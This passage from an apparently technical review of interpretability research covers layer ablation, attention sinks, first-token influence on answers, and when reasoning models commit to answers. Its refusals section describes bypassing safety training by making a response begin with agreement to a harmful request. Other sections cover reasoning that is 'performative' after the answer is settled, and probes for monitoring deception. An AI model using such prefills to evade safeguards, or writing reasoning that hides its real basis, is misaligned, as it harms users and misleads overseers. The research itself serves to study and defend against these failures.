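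Results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, illustrate the same problem. In Song and colleagues' experiment, removing any single middle or late layer hardly changed the score. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) reports a clear drop on the same test after removing layers 21 to 29 of LLaMA-2-7B together, although scores on knowledge tests barely changed. The experiments used different models, but the more obvious explanation for the different HellaSwag results is that one removed a single layer at a time and the other removed nine at once.

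For the same model and questions, the way researchers score answers can change which layers appear to matter. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the exam questions in MMLU. Only the earliest layers mattered when they compared the probabilities of the four options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the model had to write out its answer. On written solutions to school arithmetic problems, removing certain layers from Qwen3-8B, including 6, 23 and 35, sharply reduced accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

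Small errors can accumulate over a long answer. If a damaged model keeps its original next word 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 words all stay the same is 0.6%. Many changed words would be harmless, but one wrong number can spoil a solution. Layer 35 is also the last layer of Qwen3-8B, and the last layer is fragile even on ordinary text. Song and colleagues traced much of layer 35's effect to a few attention heads, which they called reasoning heads. Without a test on long answers that need no reasoning, we can't tell whether removing these heads damages the reasoning or just the writing.

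The results for arithmetic remain the hardest to reconcile. On a short sum in Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the state of one token at a time with an average state. From about the middle of the network, replacing the states of the numbers in the sum no longer affected the answer. In Llemma, by contrast, noise from random vectors still did some harm below about layer 29. Erasing one token may understate the need for late attention if other tokens hold copies of the same information. Random vectors may overstate that need because they give the attention blocks inputs that never occur in normal text.

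The largest of these models tested with attention knockout had 13 billion parameters, while Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in models with up to 405 billion. The evidence that late layers compute little for later tokens therefore covers much larger models than the evidence on when the last position stops drawing information from earlier tokens. The layer-skipping result may also extend beyond language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested protein models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that late layers had weak effects on later computation in most of them.

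### Why heavy attention can mean little

Attention weights can mislead us about what information the last position uses, because many heads put most of their attention on a token that contributes almost nothing. This token, called an attention sink, is usually the first token of the prompt, often a marker that opens every text. It is unrelated to the first token of the answer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt.

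A large attention weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector typically had 5 to 30% of the usual length in five open models. If the first token gets 80% of a head's attention and its value vector has length 0.1, it contributes 0.08. If "Italy" gets only 10% of the attention but its value vector has length 1, it contributes 0.10.

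Sinks are useful because softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head that puts all its attention on one token adds exactly nothing only if that token's value vector is zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token and adds a large vector when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the first token and adds very little.

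They argue that deep models need such a resting state because repeated attention would otherwise blend the tokens' states together. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further to other tokens when they removed the opening marker.

In models that read only from left to right, the first token also can't contain information about the rest of the prompt, so patching it between two prompts that begin with the same token has no effect, however much attention it receives. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of vision-language models in which a sink encodes structured, global information. In left-to-right models, that could apply to sinks later in the input, but not to the first token.

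Removing a sink can still do a lot of damage. If "Italy" has 10% of a head's attention and the first token has 80%, blocking the first token multiplies all the other weights by five. "Italy" then gets 50%, and a head that was nearly idle adds a large vector. The noise experiments probably have this side effect too, because they overwrite every token, including the first.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position substantially lowered the probability of the answer, whichever word was there. Yet when the last position could attend only to the first, the answer was never the top word in any attention block's output. They therefore repeated the knockout without blocking the first position. The largest drop in probability from blocking attention to the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking attention to the relation shrank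 from about 20% to less than 5%. The main peak for the relation still came in earlier layers than the main peak for the subject.

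## Why the first answer token outweighs the tokens after it

Many of the patching and removal experiments scored a single token, such as "Austin" or "Apple". Many answers run to several tokens, and the first tends to matter more than the rest. This is partly because the model writes from left to right, so every later token in an answer depends on the first, while the last affects none of the others. Beyond that, the first token matters more when it rules out more alternatives.

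### Dividing up an answer's uncertainty

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a three-token answer is

p(y₁, y₂, y₃) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

where every term also depends on the prompt. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A token's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability: 0 bits if the token is certain, 1 bit if it is as likely as heads in a coin toss. The surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole answer. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

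| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.40 | 1.32 bits | 85% |
| "York" | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 5% |
| "City" | 0.90 | 0.15 bits | 10% |

"New" has the largest share because it rules out Chicago, Boston and most other cities. After that, little is left to decide.

The chain rule works in any order, though. Suppose a model could write the second word first, and that "York" follows only "New" in this slot. "York" would then have a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and a surprisal of 1.40 bits, and "New" would be certain. The two words share information, and the surprisal from that shared information is counted at whichever word comes first.

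The first token doesn't always have the largest share of the surprisal. If a model begins an answer with "The" at probability 0.9 and continues with "Beatles" at 0.4, the second token accounts for about 90% of the two tokens' total surprisal.

### Fewer layers for later tokens

If later tokens are easier to predict, the model may also need fewer layers to predict them. Gupta and colleagues tested this on factual questions whose answers had one, two or three tokens. For each answer token, they recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, gave that token as its top prediction. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token (84% of the depth), layer 20 for the second (63%) and layer 12 for the third (38%).

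These depths fit how information moves through the grid. A result that appears at layer 27 of the answer-start position can reach layer 20 of the next position only through the written token. By layer 20, the computation of "York" can therefore use the written word "New" and whatever the lower layers of earlier positions contained, including any early traces of the full answer.

The three averages come from different sets of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so they don't track the same answers from start to finish. The tuned lens may also predict a token before the model has determined it. For example, any good predictor could easily guess "City" after "New York". Gupta and colleagues checked their result by stopping the model early and comparing its prediction with the final one, but they used the same lens to read the early prediction.

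The main results cover only correct answers. When a model is wrong, researchers can't easily tell whether it gave an answer at all or where that answer ends. For example, a model might continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world". Gupta and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5, pick out the continuations that gave a wrong factual answer and mark where each answer ended. In all four models, the second token of a two-token answer and the third token of a three-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first token.

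In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a correct multi-token answer appeared at about layer 25, while correct single-token answers appeared at about layer 15. Among wrong answers, multi-token answers did not need more layers than single-token ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the difference among correct answers arises because the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer. But common words are more likely to have their own token, so single-token answers may just be more familiar.

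### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rest of an answer depends on its first token, something lens readings don't show. They started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue.

They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English trivia and search questions. The models had to answer directly, without reasoning in writing, and another model graded the answers. Sok and colleagues left single-token answers out of their main results, since the cue would then be the whole answer. These are the results for the smallest and largest model in each family:

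| Model | Wrong answers without the cue | Wrong answers the cue corrected | Right answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 45% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,160 of 12,253 | 44% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 10,554 of 12,411 | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 45% | 5% |

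Larger models made fewer mistakes, but the cue corrected 40 to 50% of those mistakes at every size, except in the three weakest models. The token had to be correct, since a random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference.

One objection is that the cue reveals part of the answer. In the New York City example, it would remove 85% of the surprisal without the model having to recall anything. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place may still guess Paris if told that the city starts with "P".

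To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. They gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They compared pairs in which the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely, and left out questions where the correct start was already among its leading candidates. If the cue only supplied information, the model should have continued both starts with equal confidence. The four models tested were more confident after the correct start in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore recognise some correct starts, but the effect is modest.

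Written reasoning gives better evidence that Llama 3.1 8B could answer many of the corrected questions without the cue. In 16 attempts per question, the model reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

Still, the cue works better when it contains more of the answer. Without a cue, Gemma 3 27B was about equally accurate in Spanish (39.5%) and Russian (38.3%). The cue added 21.1 points in Spanish but only 6.6 in Russian. Sok and colleagues point out that the first token of a Russian answer is often a single Cyrillic letter. The weight of the first token therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer splits text.

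The researchers also supplied longer pieces of the correct answer and recorded the shortest piece that corrected each error. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer pieces combined. However, this method favours the first token. If either "New" or "York" would have been enough, the correction is attributed to "New" because it comes first. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first token corrected 47% of errors, 19% stayed wrong whatever the researchers supplied, and the remaining third or so needed two or more tokens.

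### The start of a false statement

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar difference without changing the text. They used four models' responses, in which annotators had marked hallucinated passages (those that were false or had no basis in the source). They measured the model's uncertainty at each token, for example by the entropy of its predictions, which is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens.

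Each measure's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated token higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. For the first token of a hallucinated passage, the best measures reached almost 0.8. For later tokens, every measure was only slightly above 0.5.

The chain rule would suggest this result. A model's probability may be spread over many possible names before it invents one, but once it has written the first part of a false name, the rest can be as predictable as the rest of a true one. The "first token" here is the first token of the false passage, which can come anywhere in a response. The result is an average, and how clearly the first token stood out varied widely between responses.

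In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied the first token of short factual answers by adding up the probabilities of every token that could begin a correct answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral. In nine instruction-tuned models, this total was at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. They conclude that large models often give a wrong answer even though they know the correct one.

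But in about 80% of these cases, the model started with a suitable token and went wrong afterwards, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was "Adam Smith". In Llama 3.1 70B, such cases made up 610 of 1,659 errors. The probability of "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith", and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the model knew the answer, and if they are real errors, the first token didn't determine them.

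Some of these errors may not be real. Yeom and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Sok and colleagues, an overlapping group, report 77.0% and 40.0% for the same model on the multi-token questions in those datasets. The two studies used different prompts and also scored answers differently. Yeom and colleagues matched answers against a list of accepted strings, so they may have marked correct answers as wrong when their form wasn't on the list. Such answers would often begin with the right token.

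### Refusals

The opening of a response can also affect hundreds of tokens that follow. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Qi and colleagues (2025), who argued that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. A chat model that began with a refusal usually remained safe, but the training protected it much less if someone made its response begin by agreeing to a harmful request.

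Unlike chat models, reasoning models usually begin by writing out their thinking instead of answering or refusing. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) compared three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. It identified directions associated with refusal in the chat models' states, then measured how strongly the states of both kinds of model pointed in those directions. On harmful prompts, this refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models.

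Yang and colleagues then forced the reasoning models to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety". The share of unsafe responses to harmful requests fell from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Longer openings of up to eight tokens were not consistently better.

Forcing an unusual first token has a large effect, but the first token the model normally writes doesn't necessarily decide whether it will refuse. Most responses began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. Such a token carries little information about whether a refusal will follow, and its surprisal is close to zero. Replacing it with "Safety" leads the model into a response it would rarely write by itself.

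The drop in the refusal signal may partly reflect the same habit, because the comparison at that position is between a model that has written "Okay" and one that may already have begun a refusal. A larger drop also doesn't necessarily mean a less safe model. By Yang and colleagues' measure, the gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 189% for the 8-billion-parameter one, yet the 7-billion-parameter model gave more unsafe responses.

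In their last experiment, they changed the end of the prompt instead of the response. They trained the embedding of one artificial token to make responses safer and added it after the prompt, so that it occupied the answer-start position. With no added token, 49% and 37% of the two models' responses were unsafe. The added token reduced these shares to about 5% and 2%, but a token trained in the same way for the beginning of the prompt raised them to 65% and 42%. Placing the token at the end also increased errors on a test for needless refusals from 13% to 37% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

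### Place in the text or order of commitment?

An ordinary language model fixes tokens from left to right, so the first token's influence could come from its position in the text or from being fixed first. Diffusion language models can be used to separate these explanations because they can fix tokens in any order. A diffusion model starts with a response that is all blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank and makes some of these predictions permanent, so it can fix the last word before the first.

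Wang and colleagues tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, each in a base version without safety training and a chat version with it. Before the first step, they inserted a fixed phrase somewhere in the 128-token response. The phrase was a refusal for the base versions and an agreement to the request for the chat versions. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests.

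| Place of the phrase | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal | LLaDA chat, agreement | Dream chat, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86% | 66% | 1% | 2% |
| Beginning | 8% | 11% | 94% | 74% |
| One eighth in | 17% | 25% | 72% | 32% |
| One quarter in | 35% | 36% | 51% | 20% |
| Halfway | 35% | 49% | 38% | 5% |
| Three quarters in | 42% | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The phrase was inserted equally early in every row that had one, so the differences between those rows come from its place in the text. It had by far the largest effect at the beginning, but in LLaDA, a refusal three quarters of the way through still halved the share of unsafe responses. In a left-to-right model, a phrase there could not have changed the text before it. Some of the effect may come from the grading, though, since the grader judged the whole response, including the inserted refusal.

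In Dream, a late phrase made little difference. This may be because Dream's developers started from an ordinary left-to-right model, whereas LLaDA's developers trained theirs from scratch. Dream may have kept some of the left-to-right model's reliance on the beginning of the answer.

Wang and colleagues also varied the timing by letting the models generate normally until a chosen step, then making "sorry" or "can't" permanent if either was the top prediction for any blank. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps made responses safer, but the benefit faded after step 8. A refusal signal appeared at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, but the model made it permanent in only 4%. These results support the idea that order matters, although the word's position could vary along with the timing.

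Arithmetic problems provide a cleaner test of order. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, gave three diffusion models 640 four-option problems. The response had 280 blanks for reasoning, followed by one for the answer letter. When no order was imposed, the models filled in the letter almost immediately, even though it came last in the response.

The researchers then kept the answer blank open until about halfway through the process. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer. Accuracy was higher when they delayed the answer:

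| Model | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.8% | 69.7% |

So an answer at the end of the text can be worse if the model commits to it too early, much like an answer that a left-to-right model writes before its reasoning. The experiment shows that the answer improves when the model commits to it later, but it doesn't measure how much an early answer shapes the reasoning that the model fills in around it. Reserving a blank for the answer also made the problem worse. With the blank, LLaDA-8B committed to the answer about 2% of the way through generation, compared with about 23% when it wrote freely on harder mathematics problems.

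Both a token's position in the text and the time at which the model fixes it therefore matter. On harmful requests, an early phrase had the most effect at the beginning of the text. On arithmetic, when the model fixed the answer mattered, even though the answer's position stayed the same. In a left-to-right model, the first token has both advantages because it comes first in the text and is generated first.

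### Do studies find the first token important because they score only that token?

Patching studies usually measure only how a change affects the first answer token. Such studies can't show that the first token matters more than later ones.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to add four-digit numbers and gave it wrong sums for about 5% of the training problems. The model memorised these wrong sums. For example, it might learn that 3012 + 2473 is 7143, when the correct sum is 5485. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly.

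The first digit is a good one to focus on in this model because it seems to select the calculated sum over the memorised one, and the model then produces the rest. A leading 5 leaves a thousand possible sums, so it provides little information about the other three digits.

Their other reason is weaker. They disabled blocks at different positions and found that the last position of the prompt mattered most for the prediction. But if the prediction is the first answer token, the model reads it directly from that position, so the architecture would lead us to expect a large effect there.

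The objection does not apply to the cueing experiments by Sok and colleagues or to the safety experiments, because in both the grade was based on the whole response. Snel and Oh, and Gupta and colleagues, compared several token positions, so the objection does not apply to their measurements either.

Studies that treat the first token as a stand-in for the full answer can be seriously wrong. They would count "Adam Levine" as correct when the answer is "Adam Smith", and a reasoning model that writes "Okay" and then refuses would appear to have complied.

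### When a later token decides

An answer can begin with words that don't distinguish between the alternatives. If a model is choosing between New York and New Orleans, the choice comes at the second token. If it writes "The answer is" first, the choice comes even later. In written reasoning, the model may settle on an answer well before it states one.

Yeom and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models usually put the answer first when asked a short question, while base models given the same prompts often began with filler. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer in full sentences, the answer also came later, and one response had two points of high uncertainty, the first where the model settled that the answer concerned Britain and the second where it settled the name.

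They tracked the total probability of all tokens that could begin the correct answer, to find the point in such sentences that determines the answer. This probability was close to zero except where the answer appeared, where it averaged 0.92 in correct responses and 0.77 in wrong ones. The peak is unsurprising, because an answer's first token is rarely a likely next word in the middle of another phrase. Uncertainty was a poor guide to where the answer began, since the most uncertain token in a response was the start of the answer in only 20% of cases.

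On some tasks, the first token is the easiest. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens letter by letter. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later letter. In three of the models, a probe could usually identify the first letter from the token's embedding, before any layer had run. Later letters were harder to identify from the embedding and depended more on the upper layers, which is the opposite of the pattern in multi-token facts. The prompt already specifies the word to spell, so the first letter doesn't settle anything that would make the later letters easier.

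## Answers that are settled before they are written

When a model reasons in writing, hundreds of tokens can separate the end of the question from the first word of the answer. Swapping the final state at the answer-start position still swaps the next token, but that position can attend to all of the reasoning before it. The answer may have been settled much earlier, in which case the computation at this position does little more than copy it.

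"Settled" can mean that a researcher can decode the eventual answer from a state, that the model would already give that answer if it had to answer now, or that changing the state would change the answer. Only an intervention can show the last of these. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) draws similar distinctions and adds that a state recorded before the output may still come after the model has committed. Commitment here is a point in the text, whereas the Hard Decision Layer was a depth within a single run of the model.

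### A preference that stops changing

Under greedy decoding, a model stopped partway through a response and then allowed to continue will always give the same answer, because the text so far determines the rest. Stopping and restarting a model therefore can't show when it committed to an answer, since every model would pass this test even before writing its first token.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid the problem by scoring the possible answers directly. After each token t of the response, they compute

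δ(t) = log p(yes | text up to t) − log p(no | text up to t)

Here p(yes) is the total probability that the model would continue immediately with one of a fixed list of phrases that give the answer "yes". When δ is 2, "yes" has about 88% of the probability on the listed phrases and "no" has about 12%. The model counts as committed from the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and the preference doesn't switch between then and the answer. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the answer.

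Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in five-line forms. In the basic version, it added four numbers in three steps, wrote whether the total was even or odd, and ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Two other versions changed the wording of the form or the answer words, and a fourth task asked whether one sum was larger than another. The last column comes from a second run with stricter control of the format.

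| Task | Responses | Answer appears at token | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 43 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded | 96 | 54 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, other answer words | 96 | 41 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of sums | 64 | 37 | 31.1 | 36 (correct answers) | 13.7 |

The preference stabilised before the answer appeared, but on the even-or-odd tasks the form has the model write the total and then "even" or "odd" before the verdict, and either is enough to determine the answer. In the basic form, the total comes roughly eight tokens before the verdict, and "even" or "odd" roughly four. A median lead of ten tokens therefore means that the preference settled at about the time the model wrote the total. If the stricter run used a similar form, a lead of 3.5 tokens would mean that it settled just after the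 model wrote "even" or "odd".

The means are higher than the medians, probably because some early preferences were right by luck. Zhang and colleagues also tried a live rule that marked the model as committed as soon as δ passed 2 in either direction and the preference had held for the last three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, this rule fired almost immediately and was right only 51 to 52% of the time. The model's early preferences were strong but did not predict its answer, and any that happened to be right and never switched would count as very early commitments. On the comparison task, the same rule was right 95% of the time. The rough size of the numbers may often be enough for a comparison, but whether a total is even depends on the last digit of every number.

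The preference followed the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of these its preference settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before that answer appeared.

A linear readout from layer 21 of 36 (58% of the depth) also recovered the preference, matching δ with a correlation of about 0.93 to 0.96 on each of the even-or-odd tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the readout on the reworded form after training it on the other two versions, the correlation was only 0.44.

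Changing the preference was much harder. Zhang and colleagues pushed the state at layer 24 along a direction that predicts δ. The strongest push moved δ in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6. The push reversed the preference in 1.6% of cases, and in a small test of generation it changed none of the final answers. The state may still have been important, because higher layers could still read the sums the model had already written, which a push at one position leaves intact.

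### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Replacing a whole state is a stronger intervention than pushing it in one direction. Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced states in a direct-answer run on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) with states from written reasoning. They tried each reasoning token at every second layer. They patched the final prompt position because patches there lowered the probability of the model's original answer most in a trial on 64 problems, as we would expect from the architecture.

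| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | At least one patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

Patching appears to work better than the written reasoning that the states came from. LLaMA's written reasoning failed on 211 problems, and at least one patch produced the right answer on all but six of them.

However, the last column counts a problem as solved if any patch works, and there were probably well over a thousand patches per problem. With a thousand independent attempts, even a 1% chance each time would make at least one success almost certain. Patches on the same problem aren't independent, but comparing them with a single written solution still favors patching. A fairer comparison would let the model write as many solutions as there were patches and count the problems where at least one is right. When LLaMA's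 reasoning had failed, 12.6% of patches worked on average.

The patched outputs suggest that most successful patches worked by getting the model to reason again, not by supplying a finished answer. The patched LLaMA model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning despite the instruction, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a bare answer, hardly better than without a patch.

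The results by layer support this reading. In LLaMA, about 20% of patches succeeded in the early layers, 31% in the middle ones and 30% in the late ones, with a peak of 53% at layer 17 of 32. In Qwen, patches succeeded most often at the last layer (35%). A patch there acts only through the first token it makes the model write, so it can't carry over a hidden solution. Unless that token is already the answer, it probably starts a sentence of reasoning, which the model then continues by itself.

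States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best in LLaMA (33.6%) and those from the last quarter worst (22.0%). Verbs (42%) did much better than the numbers going into a calculation (13%). When the model had plenty of room to write, the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter solved 71 to 80% of the problems, while no combination from later quarters solved more than 24%. When it had room for fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter solved the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations. Early tokens are therefore useful mostly for starting a solution, and their success is not evidence that the model had already settled on an answer.

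### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can find out when a reasoning model settles on an answer by cutting off its reasoning and adding a cue that makes it answer immediately. This forced answering measures a preference, as δ does, and the cue keeps the model from simply reproducing its original text.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied forced answering to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared it with a probe that pools the states of all the reasoning tokens so far, and with another language model that reads only the text. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering both predicted the eventual answer well from the start, while the model that read the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance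 and improved gradually.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with at least 90% confidence at every step. When asked what "New World Order" meant, for example, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". They also found cases where R1's answer really did change during its reasoning. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction switched to another answer at about the point where R1 wrote that two versions of the language differ.

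Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's state at a time, did little better than chance. A probe therefore had to search many positions to find the early answer, which was not available in a consistent form at the latest token.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, cutting off the reasoning after each sentence. They analyzed only problems that the models could not solve without reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence mostly rose in one jump, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 43 to 68% of the reasoning in that model, but often after only 13 to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b's answer was sometimes confident but later changed.

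Scalena and colleagues say the text after the jump has little or no influence on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases if the changes came before the jump and in 95% if they came after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

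However, the two conditions also differ in how much of the original text remained. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the jump, so the model had no later text to recover from. When they altered the later numbers, they left the original text up to the jump in place. The experiment shows that the text up to the jump is enough to determine the answer, but it doesn't rule out influence from the later text, and 28% of the answers did change when half the later numbers were wrong.

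### Sums that settle late

Dalton (2026) found in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from three successive stages of post-training, commits to its answer much later. On 100 additions of two- or four-digit numbers, the first and last of these versions were right 98 to 99% of the time without reasoning. When Dalton gave them two thirds of a written solution and then asked for the answer, accuracy fell to between 17 and 22%. With the complete solution, it was 89 to 96%.

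The same U-shape appeared on four- and six-digit sums when the reasoning was cut after each step. Dalton counts a model as committed from the first point after which every forced answer is correct. In every combination of sum length, model that wrote the solution and model that answered, at most 19% of cases were committed halfway through the reasoning. The maximum was 44% at 80% of the way through, and the range at the end was 40 to 84%.

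The drop in the middle could happen even if the model still has the answer. Halfway through a column addition, the text is full of partial results, and a model suddenly asked for the final answer may give one of those instead.

Written reasoning could also override an answer that the model could give directly. On ten problems, the first-stage version had written a wrong solution although both versions could answer correctly without reasoning. When Dalton supplied these wrong solutions, the first-stage version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the last-stage version seven times. Changing internal states had far less effect. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But when Dalton patched the states of eight tokens at layer 27 to reverse a carry in 64 pairs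 of problems, the model never produced the complete answer that the reversed carry implied.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before the reasoning began, the best probes found the value of A in only 18 to 26% of problems across nine models. During the reasoning, they found it almost every time. Patching in Qwen2.5-7B showed that the final answer depended on the latest reasoning steps and hardly at all on the problem statement. The format makes that likely, because by then the model has written "A = 1 + 5" and can finish without the original problem.

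Dalton found a similar dependence on recent text by blocking attention to one step of the reasoning at a time. Blocking a step in the last fifth had a direct effect on the answer's probabilities several times larger than blocking an earlier one. In these arithmetic tasks, the model still produces the answer at the answer-start position, but much of the information it uses there comes from the last few lines it wrote.

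### Why the timing differs

Dalton says the late commitment qualifies Boppana and colleagues' result, since an answer that a probe can decode early may not be one the model prefers or will keep. The distinction is sound, but it does not overturn the result on MMLU, where the answer also appeared early under forced answering. Dalton's own probes also provide little evidence about early answers, because they could detect carries but predicted the digits of the result less accurately than always guessing the most common digit.

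Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A large model can recall the answer to many MMLU questions, and writing about the options seldom changes that answer, but it has to work out the answer to a GPQA question or to one of Kudo and colleagues' problems. The smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance even on MMLU, so one model can need reasoning for a question that another doesn't. Dalton's sums are unusual because the model can often answer at once, but the written method then fills the text with other numbers.

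The measures differ as well. Zhang et al., Boppana et al. and Scalena et al. all measure when a model's preference matches the answer it eventually gives. Dalton measures when it matches the correct answer, and includes solutions that end in a wrong answer. Dalton's criterion also fails if a single later check goes wrong. A model that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would pass ten in a row only about 60% of the time. Boppana et al. average accuracy over responses at each point, so no single response has to stay the same.

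The number of possible answers matters too. An early guess is right by luck half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time with four options, but almost never on a six-digit sum. To compare the tasks fairly, researchers could take R1's responses to MMLU and to long additions and record the point in each response after which the forced answer never changes, whether or not it is correct.

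## Whether causal importance makes a good place for a probe

A patching map marks the sites where swapping the state changes the model's answer. The argument for putting a probe at one of these sites starts from the inference that the state there holds something the model uses. If that something is the property we want to monitor, such as an intention to deceive, and a simple classifier can read it, then the probe should reveal something that the model's text doesn't.

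A probe can learn a feature that merely accompanies the property in its training data, and that correlation may not hold when the probe is used. Causally important locations are appealing because information the model needs for a behaviour should be present whenever the behaviour occurs, unless the model can produce the behaviour another way.

Taken literally, though, the argument means we should always probe the readout. The readout's causal weight is 1 for every property, so we can't use that weight to judge whether the readout is a good place to look for deception.

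### The next word and other information

The readout produces a token that anyone reading the text will soon see. A probe at the readout could still help stop a response before its first word appears, or use the probabilities of words the model didn't choose. But the property of interest may be easier to find elsewhere.

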